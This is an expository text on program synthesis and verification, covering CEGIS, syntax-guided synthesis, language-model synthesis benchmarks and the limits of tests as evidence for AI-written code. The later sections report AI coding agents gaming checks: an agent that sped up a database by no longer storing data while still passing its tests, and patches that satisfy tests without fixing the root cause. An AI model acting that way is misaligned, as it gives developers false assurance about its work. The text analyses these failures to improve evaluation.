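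Examples can also be enough when the program belongs to a known, restricted class. Suppose the four-input function is a parity function, which outputs "on" when an odd number of the inputs in some fixed subset are on. There are 16 subsets and so 16 such functions. Four examples, each with a different single input on, identify the right one, because the output is "on" exactly when that input belongs to the subset. If the class is unrestricted, the same four examples leave 4,096 of the 65,536 functions. The choice of examples also matters, since the eight examples in which the fourth input is off leave two parity functions, one that depends on the fourth input and one that does not.

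Engineers who test circuits and protocols as finite-state machines can guarantee correctness with a finite set of tests if they assume a limit on the number of states in the implementation. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) describes test suites for a specification with n states that detect every fault in an implementation with at most m states, so an implementation within that limit that passes is correct on input sequences of any length. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow each found a way to construct such suites. For each state of the specification, the tester chooses an input sequence that reaches it. The suite follows each of these sequences with every continuation of up to m − n + 1 inputs, and then with inputs whose outputs distinguish the specification's states from one another.

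The two-client arbiter has four possible inputs in each step, so allowing one more state makes the suite about four times as large, and allowing ten more makes it about a million times as large. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* points out that there is usually no sensible way to limit an unseen implementation to a small number of states. A single 32-bit counter gives a program more than four billion states, and an arbiter that uses one to stop issuing grants after a billion steps would pass any practical suite.

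Newer work assumes that every state of the implementation is within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach, instead of limiting the number of states. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k, but the assumption excludes some small machines. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends test suites based on this assumption to more kinds of automata, and gives an example with a four-state specification where the assumption excludes some machines with at most four states.

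In all these cases, correctness follows from the examples plus a further premise, such as "the function is a parity function" or "the machine has at most m states". The premise is a claim about the program's behaviour on every input, so more examples cannot establish it. It has to come from another source, such as analysis of the code. The earlier checks on the two-client arbiter used the machine's complete transition table, not a sample of its outputs.

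### The reply from strong priors

People who use a good synthesiser don't treat all 65,536 functions as equally likely. People write only a small, fairly predictable subset of all possible programs, and a language model trained on their code can often guess the intended program from a few examples. On this view, the underdetermination argument is correct but matters little in practice.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether a language model could write programs from examples, using 13 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as deciding whether a 100-digit number is prime. For each task, they gave the model 100 labelled examples and asked for up to five Python programs. They kept the program that did best on another 100 examples, which the model had not seen, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 more. GPT-5-Thinking produced programs with 100% accuracy on ten tasks when it could run code as it worked,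 but on only one without tools.

The other three tasks show where the prior stops helping. One was to decide whether a number plus 47 is prime. The correct program is hardly longer than a primality test, but the model's program was right only 80.6% of the time. On a task based on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input, accuracy was 50.1%. A few lines of Python can compute those answers too, so length was not the obstacle, but the model never proposed the correct program.

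A user can detect failures of this size without trusting the prior, because a program that is wrong on a fifth of inputs has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 100 fresh random tests. The model wrote its five candidates before the second 100 examples were used, so choosing among them adds only ln 5 to the numerator of the error bound. If the chosen program passes all 100, a user can be 99% confident that its error is at most (ln 5 + ln 100) / 100, or about 6%. Passing a further 10,000 random tests lowers this bound to about 0.05%.

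A prior could support a stronger conclusion if its weights were accurate probabilities. Chan and Cotterell prove that if the target is a random draw from the prior, the final weight of the heaviest group is the exact probability that the group is correct. But the language models' weights were miscalibrated, and a user who sees only a few examples and a program that fits them cannot detect this.

The reply thus shows that a strong prior can make a correct program likely on tasks like those it has learned from. Experiments can measure how likely, but only across a population of tasks, not for the particular program a user has. On the primality task, GPT-5-Thinking arrived at the standard Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number behaves like a prime in calculations with several chosen "bases". If a program always uses the same bases, some composite numbers pass the test every time. They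 are so rare among 100-digit numbers that 10,000 random trials would almost certainly miss them, but mathematicians know how to construct them.

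## Guessing a program and checking it: from solvers to language models

A verifier reasons about a program's code for all inputs, so it can find a failure that thousands of random tests would miss. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) pairs a verifier with a synthesiser that learns from examples. The synthesiser proposes a program that fits a list of examples. The verifier checks the program against a formal specification for every input and either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is added to the list. The loop repeats until the verifier accepts a program.

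### Filling the holes in a sketch

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes Sketch, a system for programmers who know the general form of a solution but not its details. The programmer writes a partial program with ?? in place of each missing constant, and the synthesiser fills these holes. The specification can be a second program that is slow but obviously right.

Suppose the task is to find the lowest 0 in a 32-bit word and return a word with a single 1 in that position. A loop that inspects the bits one at a time will do it, and serves as the specification. A well-known trick does it in three instructions, and a programmer who remembers only its form can write:

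~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

Here ~ flips every bit and & keeps the bits that are 1 in both words. Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1 in less than a second. For x = 01010011, ~x is 10101100 and x + 1 is 01010100. They share only one 1, so the result is 00000100, which is correct.

If each hole can hold any 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill the two holes, and each would need checking on 2³² inputs. CEGIS avoids this with four steps:

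1. Start with one random input.
2. Use a SAT solver to find values for the holes that make the program agree with the specification on every input collected so far.
3. Look for any input on which the completed program and the specification disagree.
4. If there is one, add it to the collection and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the program.

The synthesis problem, "there is a program such that, for every input, the condition holds", contains two kinds of unknown, and the solver searches for one at a time. In step 2 it fixes the inputs and looks for a program, and in step 3 it fixes the program and looks for an input.

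Each counterexample eliminates every candidate that gives a wrong output on that input, including the program that just failed. Solar-Lezama found that for most sketches a few inputs cover all the corner cases. In a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesiser found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying only 600 candidates.

This holds for the programs people tend to write, but it can fail. Suppose the sketch is "accept if x = ??", and the specification accepts only one secret 32-bit code. If the solver proposes a wrong code c, the verifier may return c itself as the counterexample, which eliminates only c. The loop could then take billions of rounds.

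The guarantee covers only what step 3 checks. For sketches with integer inputs, Sketch checks only integers up to a limit that the user sets, so it guarantees nothing about larger ones. If an automatic test generator replaces the verifier, the loop runs as before, but the resulting program has only passed tests.

### Restricting the candidates with a grammar

Several research groups had built tools around similar loops, each with its own input format. In 2013, *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, defined a common problem for these tools, usually called SyGuS. A SyGuS problem consists of a background theory, such as integer arithmetic, which fixes the meaning of the symbols; a formula that the unknown function must satisfy for all inputs; and a grammar whose rules generate the expressions that the synthesiser may return.

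The grammar makes the search smaller and can also express requirements that a formula about outputs cannot, such as a limit of seven multiplications in a program that multiplies two small matrices. *Search-based Program Synthesis*, a review of the field, describes a use in cryptography, where an attacker may learn a secret key by timing a circuit. Researchers wrote a grammar that generates only circuits in which every path from input to output has the same length. A SyGuS solver then found a circuit equivalent to the vulnerable one and smaller than the best replacement designed by hand.

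A grammar can also make the problem unsolvable. Suppose it allows only linear expressions, px + qy + r, and the task is to return the larger of x and y. The input (0, 0) forces r to be 0, (1, 0) forces p to be 1, and (0, 1) forces q to be 1. The expression is then x + y, which gives 2 on (1, 1), where the right answer is 1. These four examples therefore prove that no linear expression works. In general, if no program in the grammar fits the examples collected so far, none is correct, because a correct one would fit them all.

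A synthesiser can detect this only if its search method can prove that no program fits. A synthesiser that just lists longer and longer expressions may run forever.

### The larger of two integers, by guessing

The grammar now contains x, y, comparisons with ≥, and "if … then … else …", but no constants or addition. As in the first section, the specification requires the output m to equal x or y and to be at least as large as both. The synthesiser proposes the shortest expression that fits its examples.

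The synthesiser has no examples at first, so it proposes x. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 0, y = 1, for which the candidate gives 0 but the correct output is 1. The synthesiser then proposes y, which is correct for (0, 1). The verifier returns (1, 0), for which y gives 0 but the correct output is 1.

Neither x nor y fits both examples, so the synthesiser moves on to longer expressions. The shortest of these have the form "if A ≥ B then C else D", with x or y in each place, which makes 16 expressions. Only two return 1 on both examples: "if x ≥ y then x else y" and "if y ≥ x then y else x". The synthesiser proposes the first.

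The verifier now looks for two integers on which this program violates the specification. If x ≥ y, the program outputs x, and otherwise it outputs y. Either way, the output is at least as large as both integers. No pair of integers violates the specification, so the verifier accepts the program.

In SyGuS tools the verifier is usually an SMT solver, which BoSy can also use for integer constraints. It takes the negation of the specification and searches for integers that make it true. Because it works on the inequalities themselves instead of testing pairs of integers one by one, when it finds none, that result covers infinitely many inputs.

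The two counterexamples were enough only because the grammar was so small. Alur and colleagues run the same task with a grammar that also has 0, 1, addition and subtraction:

| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

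The constant 1 and the sum x + y both fit the examples (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a synthesiser given only those examples could have returned either. In this run the verifier rejects both, and each rejection supplies a missing example. The synthesiser went through about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the verifier, because running an expression on a few examples takes far less time than checking it on all inputs.

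### The quality of the guess

The verifier's check doesn't depend on how the synthesiser arrived at its candidate. Alur and colleagues built three synthesisers with very different ways of guessing. One listed expressions in order of size, one used a constraint solver, and the third made random changes to an expression. The third kept any change that fitted at least as many examples and sometimes kept one that fitted fewer. Although its changes were random, any program it returned had passed the same check as the others and was equally correct.

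The three methods differed in how often they found a program. The constraint solver failed to finish 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems within five minutes. The method that lists expressions was faster than the random one on all but two problems in the collection.

Listing expressions works only up to a size of about 20 parts, according to Alur's slides *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*. The smallest expression that computes the largest of n numbers soon exceeds that limit, because its size grows with the square of n. In the first SyGuS competition, in 2014, only one solver found an expression for three numbers, and none did so for four. By 2017, according to *Search-based Program Synthesis*, solvers could handle 21 numbers, with an expression of size 1,621 that took 35 minutes to find.

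Better guessing made this possible. EUSolver, which won the general track of the 2017 competition, searches separately for short expressions that are right on some of the examples, such as x and y, and for short tests, such as x ≤ y. It then combines them into a decision tree, so it never has to guess the whole long expression at once.

### GPT-5 with one attempt

Language models can make the guesses too. As *Natural Synthesis* recounts, researchers in reactive synthesis began with small neural networks trained for this one task. In 2021 Frederik Schmitt, Christopher Hahn and colleagues trained a network to translate LTL formulas directly into circuits, which a model checker then verified. Later work added a repair step, and in 2024 the tool NeuroSynt ran such a network alongside a conventional synthesiser.

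Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, tested general-purpose models without additional training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt at each of the 433 specifications labeled realizable in the 2025 SYNTCOMP competition. The model had to write a finite-state machine in SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv, using at most 16,384 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word). Writing and checking together had a ten-minute limit.

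The model checker accepted 229 of GPT-5's machines. Of GPT-5's 204 failed attempts, 72 ran out of tokens before giving an answer, 51 had syntax errors, 40 violated the formula, and 41 took the model checker too long to check. The synthesis tool ltlsynt produced circuits for 396 specifications in ten minutes each, on four processor cores.

The model checker also ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's circuits. Egolf and colleagues counted these as solved, although they counted GPT-5's 41 as failures. This is reasonable because ltlsynt's method yields only correct circuits, apart from bugs in the tool, while the only reason to trust an unchecked machine from GPT-5 is the model's track record. Counting only the answers that the model checker confirmed, the score is 354 to 229.

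An LTL formula describes infinite runs, so a machine that gets stuck on every run satisfies every formula trivially. SMV allows such machines, so Egolf and colleagues set nuXmv to reject any machine that can reach a state with no next state. They also confirmed that all 229 machines were deterministic. They checked 225 of them automatically by giving two copies of each machine the same inputs and checking that the copies never differed.

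They ran similar comparisons on three other kinds of synthesis. Besides GPT-5, they used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that can run on a single graphics processor. Qwen could retry until time ran out, but its prompt never changed, so it received no information about why an attempt had failed.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5, one attempt | Qwen, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
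| Reactive systems from LTL | 433 | ltlsynt: 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Expressions from formulas (SyGuS) | 148 | cvc5: 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | PolySemist: 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Missing parts of recursive functions | 42 | Cataclyst: 41 | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 performed about as well as the specialised tools on everything except LTL. The tools and the model often failed on different problems. Together they solved 147 of the 148 SyGuS problems, so it makes sense to run both.

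The standard for counting a problem as solved varies between rows. The SyGuS solutions passed a check over all inputs. The protocols passed a model checker, but only for particular numbers of participants. The recursive functions passed a search for counterexamples that may miss some, which is strong testing rather than proof. An earlier study had proved all of Cataclyst's programs correct after they passed the same search, and Egolf and colleagues took this as a sign that the search is a good substitute for proof on these problems.

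Qwen spent much of its time repeating answers. Of its 16,824 answers to the protocol problems, only 7,326 were distinct. For one recursive function, it gave 516 answers, of which only two were distinct. A CEGIS synthesiser cannot repeat a failed candidate, because each counterexample rules out the candidate that caused it.

### Giving the model its counterexamples

In *Natural Synthesis*, published two months later, Schmitt and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany built a loop much closer to CEGIS. They used all 1,586 specifications from the same competition and removed titles and comments that might give hints. The language model had to write a module in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design, or a counterstrategy for the environment if it judged the specification unrealizable. A model checker can verify either one.

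If the model checker found a violation, the researchers sent the language model the counterexample and asked it to repair the module, up to two times. They also had the model checker test each guarantee separately, so that they could tell the language model which requirement the module had violated.

| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
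| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

The winner of the 2025 competition, ltlsynt, solved 1,297. GPT-5.5 solved 95 more than that on its first attempt and 170 more after two repairs. Counterexamples helped Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more, taking it from 104 behind ltlsynt to 58 ahead. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples from a verifier also substantially improved language models' results at learning text patterns, especially when the counterexamples came in clusters.

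The SAT solver in Sketch, a CEGIS synthesiser, can return only programs that handle every earlier counterexample, whereas a language model may repeat a mistake even after it is given the counterexample.

Most of GPT-5.5's success depended on long reasoning before it answered. With no reasoning it solved 123 specifications on the first attempt. With an average of about 1,000 reasoning tokens it solved 911, with 3,450 it solved 1,287, and at its highest setting, which averaged 6,900, it solved 1,392. Doubling the reasoning from 3,450 tokens therefore added only about a hundred solutions.

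### Why the two studies disagree

Egolf and colleagues concluded that ltlsynt was well ahead of language models on LTL, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded the opposite. The raw scores make the disagreement look larger than it is. *Natural Synthesis* lists the earlier result as 229 out of 1,586, but GPT-5 attempted only 433 of those specifications, so its success rate on the ones it tried was 53%, not 14%.

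Schmitt and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to giving the model counterexamples, asking for Verilog, allowing more reasoning and including unrealizable specifications. They also used a newer model, and neither study ran the same model under both sets of conditions, so the published numbers give only some indication of how much each change contributed.

Counterexamples cannot explain GPT-5.5's lead, because it was already ahead on its first attempt.

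The output language had a large effect. Egolf and colleagues reran GPT-5 on the same 433 specifications and asked for AIGER, a format that describes a circuit as a numbered list of gates. It solved 150, compared with 229 in SMV, and 145 of its answers had syntax errors, compared with 51 in SMV. Verilog is even further from individual gates than SMV, and models have probably seen far more of it in training.

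One specification in *Natural Synthesis* shows the advantage. A detector watches 27 clients and must signal once all of them have finished, in any order, and then start again. Any correct machine has to track which clients have finished, which takes about 2²⁷, or 134 million, states. BoSy's search would never reach a machine that large. The Verilog solution is a 27-bit register called "seen", a line that adds newly finished clients to it, a test for whether all the bits are on, and a reset. The model can write this without listing the states.

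The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than the settings suggest. Egolf and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its medium setting, but the model still produced an average of 8,930 tokens per specification, more than GPT-5.5 spent on reasoning at its highest setting. GPT-5.5 therefore solved a larger share of its specifications with fewer tokens, although the 16,384-token limit left 72 of GPT-5's attempts without an answer.

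Finally, the choice of specifications probably favoured ltlsynt in the earlier study. Egolf and colleagues left out unrealizable specifications to avoid confusing the models. This also left out every specification with no label, and a label often exists because some tool has already found the answer. ltlsynt solved 91% of the labelled, realizable specifications, against 82% of the whole set. GPT-5.5 solved both realizable and unrealizable specifications, producing 640 working systems and 752 counterstrategies in its 1,392 first-attempt solutions. Since *Natural Synthesis* counts only 458 specifications labelled "realizable", at least 182 of those systems are for specifications that the competition leaves unlabelled.

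### Cost, and benchmarks that anyone can read

The computing power behind these results is hard to compare because OpenAI does not disclose the hardware GPT-5 runs on. On the specifications each solved, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 107. Egolf and colleagues paid about $40 for the 433 attempts, or nine cents each. GPT-5.5's first attempts at all 1,586 specifications used about 11 million reasoning tokens, which would have cost roughly $110 at GPT-5's price. GPT-5.5 took about four minutes on a hard specification, whereas the competition allows each tool an hour. The models are therefore slower and more expensive on easy specifications, but their time and cost rise much less steeply on hard ones.

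The competition's specifications are public, so the models may have seen them during training, perhaps with solutions, and could recognise a formula even with its title removed. A remembered circuit has to pass the same check as a new one, so recall does not affect whether a given answer is correct. It would, however, make the success rate a worse predictor of performance on a company's own, unpublished specification. The score of 123 without reasoning is some evidence that the model was not simply recalling answers, though reasoning can also help a model recall them.

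Many of the 1,586 specifications are the same problem at different sizes. The detector, for example, appears for ten different numbers of clients. A language model that finds the general solution can write it down for any size, while a conventional tool needs more time and memory as the size grows. Schmitt and colleagues tested the systems on 57 such families at the largest size in the competition. SemML and ltlsynt each solved 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 on average over three runs, and GPT-5.5 solved 41. The language models' lead is thus concentrated in large versions of regular problems, which are common in the benchmarks.

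### When no full check exists

Hardware engineers would prefer one module that works for any number of clients. In Verilog, a module can leave this number as a parameter to be set when the module is used. Parameterized synthesis is the problem of finding such a module from a specification. No algorithm can solve this problem in general or check every proposed solution.

Schmitt and colleagues gave the models the same 57 families and asked for modules with n left open. They then ran the model checker on each module for particular values of n, up to the largest in the competition for that family. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 35 families on average, and on 38.3 when it received counterexamples. GPT-5.5 passed on 35.7 with or without them. Both models' scores are close to those for a single fixed size, so leaving n open made the task only slightly harder.

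A failure at any size is a real counterexample, but a pass covers only the sizes that the model checker tried. Suppose a module for the detector counts the finished clients in a five-bit counter and compares the total with n. It works for every n up to 31, so it passes all the checks up to 27. With 32 clients it never signals, because five bits cannot hold 32. Each check covers every input sequence of any length, but only for one value of n. Concluding that the module works for all other values is the same kind of generalisation that FlashFill makes from a few rows. Egolf and colleagues' results on distributed protocols have the same limit, because they fixed the number of participants.

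Someone could still prove that a particular module is right for every n, typically by induction. Without such a proof, the reader knows that the module works at the sizes the model checker tried and has good reason to hope it works at others.

### Correct by construction and correct by checking

A loop that returns only programs its verifier has accepted is also correct by construction, even with a language model inside it, because it cannot return a program that violates the specification. Most of its candidates are wrong, and the verifier rejects them. In deductive synthesis, by contrast, each step preserves the program's meaning, so the search passes through correct programs only, as the University of Washington slides explain.

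A user of ltlsynt therefore has to trust that every part of the synthesiser that affects the result is free of serious bugs. Someone using a language model with a verifier doesn't need to know how the model works, as long as the verifier is correct and the formula is the intended one. In practice, people often check the output of both. Egolf and colleagues ran a model checker on ltlsynt's circuits and found no violations in the 354 it finished checking.

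If the verifier does not finish, a module from GPT-5.5 has no guarantee, whereas a circuit from ltlsynt is guaranteed by the way it was synthesised. Schmitt and colleagues report that such timeouts account for a significant share of their unsolved specifications. Checking a module against an LTL formula needs far fewer resources in the worst case than synthesising one from the formula, but language models now write modules for systems so large that the model checker has become the bottleneck.

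Given enough time and memory, a conventional LTL synthesiser will either build a machine that meets the specification or show that none exists. A language model may never produce a correct module for a realizable specification, and its failure doesn't show that the specification is unrealizable. A CEGIS loop must eventually finish if the sets of candidates and inputs are both finite, as they are in Sketch, but it may run forever if the grammar allows expressions of any length.

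Solvers and language models also produce different kinds of programs. A synthesiser that tries expressions in order of size returns the shortest correct one, and BoSy can return a machine with the fewest possible states. A language model returns source code with named registers, which an engineer can read and change, unlike the gates of the synthesised AMBA arbiter. But a module can pass the model checker and still be larger than necessary, and neither study compared circuit sizes.

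## Tests as evidence about AI-written code

Most code has no formal specification to check it against, so developers usually decide whether to accept AI-written code by running tests. Each unit test checks one piece of a program on one input, so a test suite is a finite list of examples. Code that passes the suite, like a program that FlashFill infers from a few spreadsheet rows, is known to be correct only on its examples. On other inputs, the behaviour of AI-written code depends on the model's prior, which the wording of the prompt narrows.

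Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and checks it with three tests:

median([3, 1, 2]) = 2; median([5]) = 5; median([4, 4, 9]) = 4.

A function that sorts the list and returns the item halfway along passes all three tests. On [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, although the usual definition of the median averages the two middle items and gives 2.5. Every list in the tests has an odd number of items, so a function that follows the usual definition would give the same results. A fourth test with an even-length list would reveal the difference, but only a tester who had thought of that case would write it. If the model also writes the tests and has misread the request, the tests are likely to contain the same mistake.

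A test suite can also omit a whole requirement. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The changed database passed the tests, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault, because none of them required the data to be stored.

### Trying again until the tests pass

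A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing 200 random tests. If the tests were drawn after the program was written, passing them all is fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 1%.

Coding agents usually run the tests and try again if any fail. Suppose an agent writes up to 20 programs, each wrong on an independently chosen 1% of inputs and each with a 0.134 probability of passing the tests. All 20 fail with probability (1 − 0.134)²⁰, or about 6%, so the agent has a 94% chance of finding one that passes. It submits that program with a test report that looks exactly like the report for a correct one.

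Retrying does the most damage on tasks that are beyond the model. Imagine 100 tasks. On 50 of them every program the model writes is correct, and on the other 50 every program is wrong on 1% of inputs. The expected results are:

| Procedure | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 200 tests | 50 | 6.7 | 12% |
| Up to 20 attempts, 200 tests | 50 | 47.2 | 49% |
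| Up to 20 attempts, then 200 fresh tests | 50 | 6.3 | 11% |
| Up to 20 attempts, then 459 fresh tests | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |

With 20 attempts, the model passes nearly every task, so a pass no longer distinguishes the tasks it can do from the ones it can't.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has different bugs. If the model makes the same mistake every time, all 20 programs fail on the same inputs, and the chance of a wrong acceptance stays at 13%. Feedback raises that chance. An agent can normally see which tests failed and change the program until they pass, whether or not the change removes the cause. With enough revisions, a program can pass any finite test suite, just as a stored table of answers can reproduce any list of examples. Passing is then no evidence of how the program behaves on other inputs.

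Held-out tests, which play no part in writing or choosing the program, avoid this problem. If the agent's final program has a 1% error rate, it has a 13% chance of passing 200 held-out tests, however many attempts came before. It takes 459 tests to bring that chance below 1%.

If the attempts were independent and someone counted them, another remedy is to use a larger suite from the start. With 757 tests, the chance that any of 20 such programs passes is below 1%. The error bound for learning from examples accounts for choosing among candidates in the same way. No such correction works for an agent that reads the test failures, because its later programs depend on the tests.

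Held-out tests also become weaker evidence each time they are reused. If an agent learns that its program failed the held-out suite and then submits another, the suite has become part of its search. After 20 such rounds with 200 tests, the chance of accepting a wrong program is back to 94%.

Real test suites are not random samples, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A tester who knows where bugs usually occur may need only ten tests to find a bug that a thousand random tests would miss.

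### Patches that passed and were still unfit

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and the text of one issue, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests from the project on the patched code. For a year and a half, developers of new models quoted the pass rate as a measure of software engineering skill.

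METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025. The grader had passed all but 31 of the patches. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, as they would in their own project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

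Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so 100% means that maintainers accepted a model's patches as often as the human ones. Even on this scale, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the grader. The grader's pass rates were on average 24 percentage points higher than merge rates.

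The maintainers recorded a main reason for each rejected patch: it didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two are failures of correctness that the tests missed. METR found both kinds of failure, but much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was a shift from patches that failed the grader to patches that had only quality problems.

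The reviews differed from ordinary ones in ways that both helped and hurt the models. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models had only one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting might resolve many of the quality problems and doesn't present the result as a limit on what models can do.

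*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) measured part of the same gap without human reviewers. The benchmark has 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task includes constraints taken from reviewers' comments on real patches, with one set of tests for the code's function and another for the constraints. Four models wrote repairs using the same agent software. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (about 34%) violated the constraints. These failures are easier to interpret than a maintainer's refusal, because the model had been given the constraints and a program could check them.

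Security patches show why the choice of inputs matters. A patch has to block every route an attacker might take, but a test usually tries only one. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six vulnerabilities, varying the prompts and the amount of feedback. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met that standard. Some closed only a subset of the routes, and others added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. The study covered only six vulnerabilities, chosen because they were severe and complex, so its low success rate can't be generalized to all bug fixes.

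### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI reports that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, some because they were too narrow and others because they were too wide. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give typical causes in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A test may require an exact function name or error message that the task never mentioned, or check for behaviour that neither the instructions nor the existing code calls for.

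For inductive synthesis, such a test is a false example, which can rule out every correct program except those that happen to share the original author's wording. OpenAI also found that parts of the benchmark had leaked into models' training data. The two faults can reinforce each other, since a model that has seen the original patch is more likely to guess a name that the issue doesn't mention.

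METR's data look milder. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the grader and found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues involved. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and it came from three projects, so it does not contradict OpenAI's audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

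Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to reduce both kinds of error. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the first version's tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The grader runs hidden tests, but it also uses several other checks:

- It runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. A test that passes there has not detected the problem.
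- It limits which files a patch may touch and how large it may be.
- For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution.
- A language model reviews the patch against criteria the maintainer has written.

Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader rejects it. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

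Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more mandatory criteria, and a patch that misses any of these scores zero. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in nearby code that the prompt did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On FrontierCode 1.1 they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. These are weighted quality scores, not percentages of correct programs.

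One task from the first version, which asked for a new function to print all warnings, shows how far the criteria go beyond behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the other lines directly to the same place. The output was identical, so no test of it could have detected the difference, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

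Cognition's own audits show how hard it is to get the examples right. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, often because review found subtle edge cases. In one task, an agent found a security vulnerability in the project's code. Cognition did not plan to release the first version's tasks, which keeps them out of training data but also makes it hard for outsiders to audit the grading.

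### Testing a property on many inputs

A property-based test replaces the expected output with a condition that every output must meet, and the hand-picked input with a generator that produces many inputs, usually at random. For a program that returns the larger of two integers, the condition can be the formula from the first section: m = a or m = b, m ≥ a, and m ≥ b. The test runs the program on, say, 1,000 random pairs and checks the formula each time.

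The tester no longer has to work out 1,000 answers by hand, and the generator will produce inputs that nobody thought of. The condition is also a formal specification, the kind of statement a verifier could prove for all inputs, though the property-based test checks it only on a sample. A failing test gives the tester a counterexample, but a passing test may still miss rare failures such as the faulty login function's secret code, as with any random testing.

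A weak property is harder to notice. By definition, at least half the items in a list are no larger than the median, and at least half are no smaller. This looks like a good property for testing a median function, but the faulty version satisfies it on every list, so even a million random lists would not reveal the error. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the faulty version returns 3. Three of the items are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller, so 3 satisfies the property, as does the correct answer, 2.5.

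Lorica's main example is lean-zip, which implements a widely used compression format. Compressing any data and then decompressing it must give back the original. Testers like this property because it needs no expected output, but two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it without compressing anything. Compression works largely by shortening repeated passages, and random bytes contain few long repeats, so a simple generator of random test data would barely exercise that part of the code. In lean-zip, the property has a machine-checked proof that covers every input, and AI agents have optimised the code while the proof was checked again after each change.

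### Comparing with a reference implementation

Differential testing compares a program's outputs with those of a reference program, as CodeARC did with its hidden functions, so the tester doesn't have to supply expected outputs or a property. For example, comparing the faulty median with a standard library's median function on random lists, about half of which have an even length, will expose the fault within a few lists.

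The method suits rewrites of existing software. *Announcing tpcgen-cli 4.0* (Lamb, 2026) describes a program, written with the help of AI agents, that generates data for database benchmarks. Its TPC-DS output matches the official generator's byte for byte, and the developers tested every valid dataset size. The official generator defines the correct output, and the main input is the dataset size, so these tests come close to covering every possible input.

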